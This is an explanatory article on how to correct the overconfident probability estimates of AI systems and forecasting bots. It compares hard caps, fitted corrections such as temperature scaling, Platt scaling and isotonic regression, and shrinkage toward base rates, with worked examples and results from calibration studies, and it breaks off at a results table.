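# When to Cap or Shrink the Confidence of Overconfident AI Systems

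## Stated probabilities, calibration and the possible corrections

Many AI systems attach a probability to a forecast, a diagnosis or an answer. This stated probability is the system's estimate of how likely an event is, or how likely its own answer is to be right. People who act on stated probabilities need them to be calibrated, which means that they match what happens. For example, about 80% of the answers given at 80% should prove right. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to state probabilities that are too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models six sets of questions and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were right.

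Averages like these cover very different systems. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had several models read values from images of charts and tables, with 102 scored answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. Stated confidence alone doesn't distinguish the two models. Someone with a record of their past stated probabilities and the correct answers would take a 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol at face value and read a 98% from Gemini as about 84%. Even 84% would be a poor estimate for any particular Gemini answer, since the model got 92.6% of the two-step questions right but only 67.6% of the supposedly easier one-step questions.

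Suppose a system states 99% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 91 are right. The natural correction is to state 91% next time. This is a good correction if the next question resembles the previous 100, if nothing distinguishes the nine wrong answers from the rest, and if 100 results are enough to estimate the system's accuracy. Most disagreement about correcting overconfident systems comes from doubts about one of these conditions.

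### Where the number comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. One way to measure the model's confidence in an answer is to combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

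Outsiders often cannot see a model's token probabilities, so they commonly ask the model how confident it is. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) requests an integer from 0 to 100 and explains that 70 means "moderately confident". The model generates this number as text, like any other output. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probabilities. It takes the probabilities of the ten digits at the point where the model is about to write its confidence, and uses them to compute a weighted average. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95 and 7 as 0.75. If 9 has probability 0.6 and 7 has probability 0.4, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87.

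The remaining way to get a confidence figure is to run the same question several times. If seven of ten runs give the same answer, that answer's confidence is 70%. In forecasting, each run already yields a probability, so the usual step is to average them.

These methods measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. A token probability measures how likely a particular wording is to follow the preceding text, so a true answer that can be worded five ways may get a low probability for each. Agreement between runs measures repeatability, and a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. A written confidence number partly reflects how people write about confidence. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that written confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence for the same questions.

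The text before an answer matters nearly as much as the choice of method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five open models and four datasets and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. A correction fitted in one setting would therefore usually move scores in the wrong direction in the other.

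The probabilities a model states for mutually exclusive options may not sum to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four such options, and the average totals ranged from about 135% to 243% when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, and from about 198% to 315% when it presented the answer as the model's own. Michael and colleagues handled milder cases in their data by dividing each number by the total, which is itself a correction, made before anyone checks the model's record.

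### Calibration, overconfidence and ranking

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration in machine learning. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right with probability p. Overconfidence means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the outcomes justify. For a set of answers, the usual measure is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, which is 8 points in the round-number case. For yes-or-no events, low probabilities can also be overconfident, as when a system gives 2% to events that happen 10% of the time.

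Some current models are underconfident. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about land change in satellite images, found that on questions a model could answer by computing from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 gave an average confidence of 0.71 and was right 94.2% of the time, so lowering its confidence would make its calibration worse. Across the test, Opus gave a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 1.9% of its runs and was right in all of those. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident, giving at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and being right in 84.9% of those.

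Ranking is a separate property. It measures how well the stated probabilities order likelier cases above less likely ones, regardless of how high or low the probabilities are overall. The common measure is AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random ordering, and 1 is perfect.

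A forecaster can be calibrated without any ability to rank cases by likelihood. Suppose an event happens in 30 of 100 cases, and a forecaster gives every case a 30% probability, which is the base rate, or how often the event happens overall. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one case from another. A better forecaster might give 90% to 20 of the cases and 15% to the other 80, with the event happening in 18 of the first group and 12 of the second. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and they show which cases are more likely to have the event.

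The reverse combination also occurs in practice. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of a set of mathematical conjectures and then asked it to try 87 of them. The average estimate was 61.7%, but the model resolved only 10.3%. It still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to resolve. The estimates were therefore badly wrong as probabilities but useful for deciding where to spend effort, and replacing them all with 10% would have removed that information.

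### Three scores

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. In the round-number case, each of the 91 right answers scores (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001 and each of the nine wrong ones scores 0.99² = 0.9801, for an average of 0.088. If the system had given 91% for every answer, it would have scored 0.082. Better ranking also lowers the score. Of the two calibrated forecasters above, the one who always gives 30% scores 0.21 and the other scores 0.12.

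On questions with four options, a system that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on such questions, and five did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and the best two scored 0.103.

The log score uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened:

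Log score = −(1/n) Σ ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is again better in this form. The 91 right answers score −ln 0.99 = 0.01 each and the nine wrong ones −ln 0.01 = 4.61 each, for an average of 0.42. If the system had stated 91% for every answer, the average would have been 0.30. The two scores differ most at extreme probabilities. If the system had stated 99.9% instead of 99%, with the same nine mistakes, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.088 to 0.090, while its log score would have risen from 0.42 to 0.62. At 100%, a single mistake makes the log score infinite. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe.

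Expected calibration error, or ECE, ignores everything except calibration. The analyst sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share right in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The round-number case has one bin and an ECE of 0.08. ECE measures the size of the errors but not their direction. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 60 have a stated confidence of 95% and 51 of them are right (85%), while the other 40 have a stated confidence of 65% and 30 are right (75%). Each bin is off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10, even though the first bin is overconfident and the second is underconfident. If all 100 answers go in a single bin, the two errors nearly cancel and the ECE falls to 0.02. Choosing a correction therefore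 requires the signed gap in each bin. In the study of conjectures, the ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between 61.7% and 10.3%, which can only happen when practically all the error is in the same direction.

ECE also hides differences between subjects. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions to each of six models and found an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. A doctor who knew only the pooled figure would trust the answers on social and preventive medicine too much. ECE also ignores whether a system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so it can favor a system that reports much the same confidence every time. The forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*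 describes a small test in which GPT-4o ranked first on ECE because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores models on prediction-market questions, likewise warns that a model can have a low ECE without having a low forecasting loss.

### The corrections

Each correction takes a stated probability p and returns a new one, q. Several of them work on the log-odds, L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.3 at 91%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. The steps from 91% to 99% and from 99% to 99.9% are about equally long on this scale, which is appropriate because each cuts the stated chance of error roughly tenfold.

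| Correction | Formula | Settings in this example | 99% becomes | 70% becomes | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | q = p, but never above the upper limit or below the lower one | limits 95% and 5% | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Linear shrinkage | q = (1 − w)p + w·r | w = 0.2, reference point r = 50% | 89.2% | 66% | 26% |
| Temperature scaling | L(q) = L(p) / T | T = 2 | 90.9% | 60.4% | 33.3% |
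| Platt scaling | L(q) = a·L(p) + b | a = 0.5, b = −0.5 | 85.8% | 48.1% | 23.3% |
| Extremizing | L(q) = a·L(p) | a = 2 | 99.99% | 84.5% | 5.9% |

A temperature of 2 happens to solve the round-number case almost exactly. It takes the square root of the odds, so 99 to 1 becomes about 10 to 1, or 90.9%. But it also lowers every 70% to about 60%, even if the 70s were already well calibrated. The cap doesn't change the 70s, and it lowers the 99s to 95%, which is still too high for this system. In a network that chooses among many options, temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by T before the network converts them to probabilities. With two options, this is the same as dividing the log-odds by T.

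Platt scaling can move a probability from above 50% to below it, which temperature scaling cannot do. Dividing by T leaves 50% unchanged and keeps any higher number above 50%, however large T becomes. Adding the constant b can move a number across 50%, as happens to the 70% in the table. This matters for a model that gives 80% or more to everything and is right less than half the time.

None of these corrections makes a system better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that a strictly increasing function keeps all cases in the same order, so any group of answers a user could select with a threshold before the correction can still be selected afterward with a different threshold. Temperature scaling, extremizing and Platt scaling with a positive slope are all strictly increasing,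 and so is linear shrinkage toward one fixed point, unless it moves every value all the way to that point. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut the ECE of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 and left the AUC at 0.723. A cap does slightly worse at preserving the order, because it gives 96% and 99.9% the same value and loses any information in the difference.

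Extremizing looks out of place in a list of remedies for overconfidence, since it moves probabilities away from 50%. It comes from research on combining several people's forecasts, where the average is often too timid because each forecaster holds only part of the information. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) traces uses of the technique back as far as 1978. Temperature scaling became popular with neural networks that were too sure of themselves. The two literatures have different vocabularies and use the same function. Dividing the log-odds by T is multiplying them by a = 1/T, and in terms of probabilities both come to

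q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

When a = 1, probabilities don't change. When a is below 1, which means T is above 1, they move toward 50%, so at a = 0.5 an 80% becomes 67%. When a is above 1, they move away from 50%, and at a = 2 the same 80% becomes 94%. Extremizing with a = 2 and then scaling with T = 2 returns the original probability. Forecasting researchers call moving probabilities toward 50% "anti-extremizing", and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) treats extremizing and anti-extremizing as adjacent cases of one problem. An analyst who fits a to a record therefore doesn't need to decide beforehand whether the system is overconfident, since a fitted value above 1 would mean its probabilities were too close to 50%.

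The formula has a hidden assumption, which is that 50% is the right centre. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) points out that extremizing takes a pivot as well as an amount, and that the pivot settles the direction. Take an event with a base rate of 10% and a forecast of 20%. Doubling the log-odds around 50% pushes the forecast down to 5.9%. Doubling its distance from the base rate instead gives

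L(q) = L(0.1) + 2 × (L(0.2) − L(0.1))

and the result is 36%. The same forecast and the same amount of extremizing lead to opposite conclusions, and shrinking has the same ambiguity in reverse. The version with a base rate b₀ as its pivot is Platt scaling with the constant fixed at (1 − a)·L(b₀), so the difference between "temperature" and "Platt" is partly a question of where the neutral point lies.

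According to *FutureEval*, a benchmark run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, most of the winning AI forecasting bots combine corrections by averaging several forecasts, applying a calibration step and then capping the result at a minimum and a maximum.

There are four competing proposals for handling an overconfident system: put a hard cap on its stated probabilities, rescale them by a rule fitted to past results, shrink them toward a base rate, or leave them alone and either retrain the model or change how people use its output. The right choice depends on whether the probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, whether the errors are rare blunders or a general exaggeration, whether there are enough past results and they still apply, and how much harm a wrong number would do.

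## The case for a hard cap on confidence

A cap is the crudest correction and the easiest to apply, because it requires only a choice of limits and no record of past results. Many of its defenders build forecasting bots, and their argument starts from how tournaments score forecasts.

### Rare blunders and small rewards

Suppose a bot is choosing between 97% and 99.9% for an event that looks nearly certain. Compared with 97%, a forecast of 99.9% improves the log score by 0.029 nats (the unit when the score uses natural logarithms) if the event happens, and worsens it by 3.4 nats if it doesn't. One miss cancels the gain from about 115 successes, so 99.9% is the better choice only if the bot is wrong less than once in about 116 such cases.

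Bots often miss that standard for reasons that have little to do with how likely the event is, such as mistaking an old article for current news or misreading what would count as a yes. Metaculus' *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026* collects lessons from 37 bot makers. One lost 90 points because the bot didn't account for the Metaculus convention that the event in a question has not happened yet. Another traced their bot's worst miss, almost twice as large as its second worst, to a similar convention about dates. A third wrote that "many bots would benefit from capping/clipping their predictions."

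The usual claim that one overconfident blunder can erase a season's gains is true of ordinary bots but exaggerated for the best ones. Metaculus ranks bots by peer score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bot gave to what happened divided by the geometric mean of what its competitors gave. If the competitors gave the actual outcome 10% and the bot gave it 0.1%, the bot loses 460 points. With its confidence capped at 97%, the bot would have given that outcome 3% and lost 120. Metaculus reports that the winning bot in the spring 2026 tournament earned 5,442 points over 288 questions, or about 19 per question, so a 460-point loss would have wiped out its gains from about 24 questions. The same loss would have erased all the gains of a middling bot that averaged 1.5 points over the tournament's 297 questions.

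Some of the cap's appeal in tournaments also comes from risk aversion. accelxr's *Automated Oracle*, a survey of forecasting systems, notes that a single mistake at 99% can dominate a log score, so a cautious forecaster with few questions may hedge toward 50%. Someone with 50 questions and a prize at stake may reasonably care about the worst case as well as the average, but this isn't evidence that the original 99% was too high. The bot makers' experience is mixed too. One allowed forecasts as extreme as 0.1% and 99.9% and thought it "didn't change much", while another abandoned fixed adjustments because they seemed to do more harm than good. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found no link between capping and score in spring 2026, though the previous survey had found one.

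The better practical argument for a cap is that blunders are too rare to show up reliably in a short record. A bot whose 99.9% forecasts come true only 98.7% of the time has a better than even chance of making no mistakes in 50 such forecasts. Its builder would then see no reason to correct anything. A cap protects the builder until the record is long enough to reveal the problem.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

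A more general argument for caps applies to anyone who states a near-certain probability, whether or not anybody is keeping score. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed it for catastrophes that experts consider extremely unlikely. When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. The probability that matters to everyone else is

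P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

where X is the disaster. Suppose the report has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening if it does. The second term is then one in a million, so the disaster is about a thousand times likelier than the report's figure. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

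Serious flaws in research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the same scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which took about 30 steps to arrive at a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole analysis would have a 0.3% chance of containing an error, more than a million times the risk it reported. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found and repaired a real gap in the safety argument, and the risk estimate remained tiny.

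The same reasoning applies to more extreme numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, and objects that the chance of an error in the estimate is far larger. Cook (2010), in *Probability a number is prime*, considers a program that tests whether a large number is prime and reports a chance of error below one in 10⁵⁰. A bug in the program and a hardware fault are each more likely than that.

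*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) extended the point to high probabilities and everyday claims. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, most of the incumbent's real chance of losing comes from the possibility that the model is broken. The modeller may have got confused, or someone may have swapped the candidates' names when publishing the result. Alexander calls the model's figure the "internal confidence" and the figure a reader should adopt the "external confidence".

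Real election models have produced similar, if less extreme, numbers. Just before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecasting site Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, the site explained that a more conservative assumption would give about 95%, and warned that win probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate. Clinton's loss alone can't settle what the right number was, but changing that one assumption would have made her estimated chance of losing at least two and a half times as high.

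Now take an AI system that gives an event 99.9%. Suppose its reasoning has a 95% chance of being sound, and the event is a coin flip if it isn't:

0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.974

The external confidence is 97.4%. A 5% chance of unsound reasoning is a plausible assumption, because a bot that takes 30 steps to reach a forecast, each of them 99.8% reliable, completes all 30 without an error only 94% of the time.

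With these settings, no forecast can end up above 97.5%, even if the system states 100%. The formula is linear shrinkage, which moves every probability 5% of the way toward 50%, so a flat cap approximates it only near the top of the range.

| Stated probability | After the formula | After a flat cap at 97.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 59.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 80% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 95% |
| 99% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
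| 99.9% | 97.4% | 97.5% |

A cap imitates the formula better than it appears to, at least under the log score, because it corrects the errors that cause large losses and leaves only those that cause small ones. If the formula is right, someone who states 80% when 78.5% would be correct loses 0.0007 nats on average. Stating 99.9% when 97.4% would be correct loses 0.06 nats, nearly 90 times as much.

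### Objections to the argument

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is a reason to move a probability near 0 or 1 toward the middle, because there is almost no room on one side and practically any other value lies toward the middle. They accept that for middling probabilities, a flawed argument could as easily be too cautious as too bold, so doubt about it is no reason to move the number either way. Alexander argues that evidence moved us away from our starting estimate, so a flaw in the evidence moves us back toward it. If an incumbent had even odds before anyone ran the model, the odds are roughly even again once the model turns out to be broken.

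*Advancing Certainty*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer komponisto, argues against lowering confident estimates on general grounds. It holds that the chance of your model being wrong is a belief like any other. That belief needs reasons, and it belongs inside the model, where it will already have affected the result. On this view, the right response to a past error is to find its cause and remove it, as a programmer debugs code. The post treats Lord Kelvin's underestimate of the age of the Earth as weak evidence against a calculation made today, because physicists know what he overlooked. Alexander replied, in the discussion under his own essay, that the proper comparison is with earlier scientists who also knew their predecessors' mistakes and meant to avoid them, but made new ones.

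The bot maker who lost 90 points recommends telling the system about the convention it had missed. This prevents that loss without lowering confidence in correct forecasts, but no one can do the same for a mistake that has yet to appear. This suggests that a cap should start low for a new system and rise as its builder finds and removes the causes of large misses. It also suggests checking, before applying any cap, whether the system already allows for its own misreadings when it states 97%, because lowering the number again would then count the same doubt twice.

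The most serious weakness is the term P(X | unsound), which Ord and colleagues call the hardest part of their formula to estimate. They admit to having very little idea what value to give it in the collider case. The example above used 50%. With the same 95% chance of sound reasoning, a value of 90% would give 99.4% confidence, and a value of zero, for errors that reverse the answer, would give 94.9%. The formula therefore supports ceilings from about 95% to above 99%, depending on a value that is mostly guesswork. It does establish that 99.9% confidence requires either very reliable reasoning or a conclusion that would probably hold even if the reasoning failed.

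Independent arguments can supply that reliability. If two lines of reasoning each have a 5% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the external confidence rises from 97.4% to 99.8%. Ord and colleagues credit the Large Hadron Collider's safety review with this structure, since its later arguments matter only if the earlier ones fail. Bots that average several runs often lack this independence because the runs share flaws. If all the runs misread the question, they count as only one argument. One bot maker in the Metaculus collection described a bot that made the same "very silly assumption across every quasi-independent predictor".

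### When a 95% cap pays

Since nobody can measure the terms of the formula precisely, it helps to turn the problem around and ask how much doubt would justify a given cap. Take a system that states 99.9%, and let r be the rate at which such forecasts actually come true. Lowering them to 95% changes the expected log score by

r × ln(0.999 / 0.95) − (1 − r) × ln(0.05 / 0.001) = 0.0503r − 3.912(1 − r)

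where a positive result is a cost. If the system is right about itself and r is 99.9%, the cap costs 0.046 nats per forecast. If r is really 95%, the cap saves 0.148 nats. The saving is about three times the cost, so the cap is worth having once the second case is more than about 24% likely.

Under the Brier score, capping breaks even when the chance that the system is overconfident is 50%. The expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of its distance from the true rate, so confusing 95% with 99.9% adds 0.0024 in either direction. Someone who weighs confident errors as the log score does should cap on a moderate suspicion of overconfidence, while someone who judges by the Brier score should cap only if they think overconfidence is more likely than not.

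We can restate both results as thresholds for a system's past accuracy. A cap improves the average score if the system's 99.9% forecasts come true less often than the rate in this table.

| Cap | Break-even accuracy, log score | Break-even accuracy, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.8% | 94.95% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 97.45% |
| 97% | 99.1% | 98.45% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.45% |

The 97.4% in the worked example is below both figures for a 95% cap, though only just for the Brier score. The expected log score, where lower is better, would be 0.180 for stating 99.9%, 0.128 with the cap, and 0.120 for stating exactly 97.4%. The cap therefore achieves almost nine tenths of the possible improvement, and applying it doesn't require knowing the 97.4% figure.

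These break-evens apply to forecasts of 99.9%. A 95% cap also lowers 97% forecasts to 95%, which improves the log score only if those forecasts come true less than 96.1% of the time. A system with many justified 97% forecasts and few overconfident 99.9% forecasts could therefore score worse overall with the cap. The same cap can also be too low for one system and too high for another. In Sánchez's chart-reading test, a 95% cap would leave GPT-5.6 Sol underconfident and Gemini 3.1 Pro still at least eight points too confident.

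### Lotteries, long lists and arithmetic

A flat cap fails badly on some ordinary questions. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, any given ticket has a 99.99999% chance of losing. Capping confidence at 95% gives the ticket a 5% chance of winning, which is 500,000 times too high. If the prize is $5 million, a ticket worth 50 cents on average appears to be worth $250,000.

The inside/outside formula handles the lottery well, though critics sometimes present that case as a refutation of the whole argument. Ord and colleagues themselves repeat the remark that nobody could run a lottery if people could not predict probabilities below one in a million. If someone has misunderstood how the lottery works, that misunderstanding is no more likely to favour this ticket than any other, so the ticket's chance given unsound reasoning is still about one in ten million. That is nearly the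 same as its chance given sound reasoning, so the answer barely moves. Alexander makes this reply, and a commenter under *Advancing Certainty* reached a similar one: a mistake in your calculation is no evidence that you will win, so you should fall back on what usually happens to lottery players. A flat cap amounts to assuming the same fallback for every question, which is absurd for the lottery.

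Setting a minimum probability for every outcome causes problems when there are many mutually exclusive outcomes. Suppose 200 films are eligible for an award, and a system gives the favourite 90% and divides the other 10% equally among the rest, about 0.05% each. A 1% minimum raises the other 199 films to a combined 199%, and the total to 289%. The usual repair is to divide everything by the total, but this cuts the favourite to 31%, when the rule was meant to trim only a little excess confidence. No set of probabilities can satisfy the rule and still add up to 100%, because 200 outcomes at 1% or more add up to at least 200%. With a 5% minimum, the same contradiction begins at 21 outcomes.

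A related problem affects separate yes-or-no questions. If a system is 99.9% sure of each of ten independent events, it should be about 99% sure that all ten will happen. Capping each event at 95% and multiplying gives about 60%, while capping only the combined forecast gives 95%, so the answer depends on whether someone asked one question or ten.

Simple arithmetic is harder to judge. Chris Hallquist argues in *Yes, Virginia, You Can Be 99.99% (Or More!) Certain* that a person can be at least 99.99% certain that 53 is prime. If 53 were composite, it would have a prime factor below 8, but 2, 3, 5 and 7 all leave remainders. Hallquist was answering an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which claimed that anyone who made 10,000 such independent statements would get more than one wrong. The stock example supporting Yudkowsky's side is a 2006 chat that de Blanc (2008) published in *Infinite Certainty*.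 One person agreed to pay $100 if any number they declared prime turned out not to be. They were right about 41, 43 and 47, but then declared that 51 was prime, when it is 3 × 17.

Hallquist thinks the player grew careless and checked 51 less thoroughly than a single question would deserve. That seems right, and how thoroughly an answer is checked matters for AI systems too. If a system divides 53 by four small primes and reports the remainders, more than 95% confidence is justified, and still more is justified if it has run a well-tested program. But a system that calls 51 prime because it looks like a prime may state the same 99.9% without that justification. A cap set for that system would also lower the confidence of systems that had properly checked their answers.

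Defenders of caps can accept all of this and set different limits for different types of question. Lotteries and other mechanical random processes need no cap. The cap might be 99.99% for arithmetic that a program has checked and 97% for questions that depend on reading the news. When a question has a list of possible outcomes, the builder can cap the most likely outcome, spread the excess probability over the others and remove the minimum probability.

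A bot maker in the Metaculus collection uses a more systematic version. The bot starts from a base rate for the type of question, and a hard cap limits how far the language model can move the forecast from there. With a limit of three units of log-odds, for example, a forecast that starts at 50% can end up anywhere between about 5% and 95%, which is the familiar flat cap. One that starts at 0.1% can end up between 0.005% and 2%, and the forecast for the lottery ticket can rise to at most one in 500,000. The flat cap is therefore reasonable for questions that start near even odds and fails worst on questions that don't.

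This flexibility requires someone to sort the questions and choose a base rate or a limit for each type, and much of the cap's appeal was that it needed no such judgments. A misread question may also be put in the wrong category and get the wrong cap.

### Ties above the cap

A cap also discards information about which answers are most likely to be correct. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 99.9% confidence and another 100 at 96%, and is well calibrated at both levels. Probably none of the 99.9% group are wrong, and about four of the 96% group are. A reviewer with time to check 100 answers would check the 96% group and catch all four errors. After a cap at 95%, both groups show the same confidence, and a reviewer who picks 100 of the 200 answers at random catches two errors on average.

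A cap erases the most differences in confidence for the systems that seem to need it most, because they give most of their answers near the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average confidence in the chart test implies that at least 56% of its answers were above 95%, and a 95% cap would have given all of those the same number. For Gemini 3 Flash in the satellite-image test, a 90% cap would have given about eight runs in nine the same confidence. How much this matters depends on whether accuracy also differs near the top. If a system is right equally often at 96% and at 99.9%, the cap removes no useful information by merging the two.

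Users who only need a reasonable probability for one decision may never notice the ties a cap creates, unless they act only above a threshold that capped probabilities can't reach. Users who sort or select answers can do so with the original number and use the capped one as the probability. A builder who wants one number for both uses can use linear shrinkage instead. Moving every probability 10% of the way toward 50% turns 99.9% into 94.9% and 96% into 91.4%, but it also lowers every 80% to 77%, whether or not those estimates were too high.

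## The case for a correction fitted to past results

Anyone who sets a cap has to choose the limit mostly by judgment, but a record of past probabilities and outcomes can replace much of that judgment. If a system's 99% answers have been right 91% of the time and its 80% answers 70% of the time, the record shows the direction and size of the error at each level. Supporters of fitted corrections use that record to determine how far to move every probability. The same procedure lowers the probabilities of an overconfident system, raises those of an underconfident one and barely changes those of a calibrated one. It also corrects probabilities in the middle of the range, which a cap leaves unchanged.

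### Temperature scaling, step by step

The builder starts with held-out data, which are questions with known answers that were left out of the model's training. Training questions are unsuitable because a large network gets nearly all of them right, which makes its near-certainty look justified. Suppose the system answers 200 held-out questions, with 99% confidence in 100 of its answers and 80% confidence in the other 100. It gets 91 of the first group right and 70 of the second.

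The builder then tries different values of T. For each value, they divide the log-odds of all 200 probabilities by T, convert the results back to probabilities and compute the average log score. In this record, the score is 0.531 at T = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0.480 at T = 3. The best score is 0.458, at a T of about 1.9. The search is quick because T is the only number to find. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second.

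From then on, the builder divides the log-odds of every new answer by 1.9. A 99% becomes 91.8%, an 80% becomes 67.5%, and a 95%, which never appeared in the record, becomes 82.5%. The first two results differ slightly from the frequencies in the record because one number can't fit both groups exactly. The ECE on these 200 answers falls from 0.09 to about 0.017. That figure overstates the improvement because the builder chose T to fit the same answers, so a fair test needs a new set of questions.

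The builder could also choose T by minimizing the ECE directly, as Shen did. The log score is the safer target because it is a proper score, while the ECE can change depending on how the analyst draws the bins.

### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

Platt scaling uses the same procedure to fit its two numbers, the slope a and the constant b. For the 200 answers above, the best fit is a = 0.46 and b = 0.21, which reproduces both frequencies, 91% and 70%. Two free numbers can always match two groups. With a third group, Platt scaling usually couldn't match every frequency exactly either, because it fits a straight line on the log-odds scale. So it can't fully correct a system that is well calibrated up to 90% and badly overconfident above that.

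Histogram binning corrects probabilities without a formula. The builder sorts past answers into bins by their stated probability, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and replaces each new probability with the share of past answers in its bin that were right. This can correct any pattern of error, even when answers given at 90% are right less often than those given at 70%. But all answers in a bin get the same corrected probability, while answers at 89.9% and 90.1% may get very different ones. The correction is unreliable in bins with few past answers.

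Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and the data determine where the steps fall. Suppose a system gave 20 answers at each of five confidence levels, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99%, and was right on 60%, 55%, 75%, 70% and 90% of them. Accuracy drops twice as confidence rises. The method averages the neighbouring levels wherever a drop occurs, so it corrects 60% and 70% confidence to 57.5%, 80% and 90% to 72.5%, and 99% to 90%.

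If all 20 top answers had been right, isotonic regression would have turned 99% into 100%, and a single later mistake at that level would make the log score infinite. A cap is therefore still useful when isotonic regression is fitted to a short record. Isotonic regression also creates ties, as a cap does. In Shen's tests of 11 small language models on two sets of questions, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3.

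| Method | What the builder fits | What it can correct | What it can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | Exaggeration by the same factor at every level of log-odds | An overall shift up or down |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Exaggeration and an overall shift | Errors confined to part of the range |
| Histogram binning | One number per bin | Errors of any shape | Differences within a bin |
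| Isotonic regression | A staircase | Any pattern in which higher confidence never means lower accuracy | Reversals, and differences within a step |

### Why one number was enough for image networks

The flexible methods look better on paper, so it was a surprise when the simplest one did best. Guo and colleagues tested 19 combinations of network and dataset. The tasks ranged from telling apart 200 species of birds to judging the sentiment of film reviews. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19, and the exception was a network with an ECE of only 0.009 to begin with. It also beat isotonic regression in 16 of the 19. These are some of their results:

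| Dataset and network | ECE before | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
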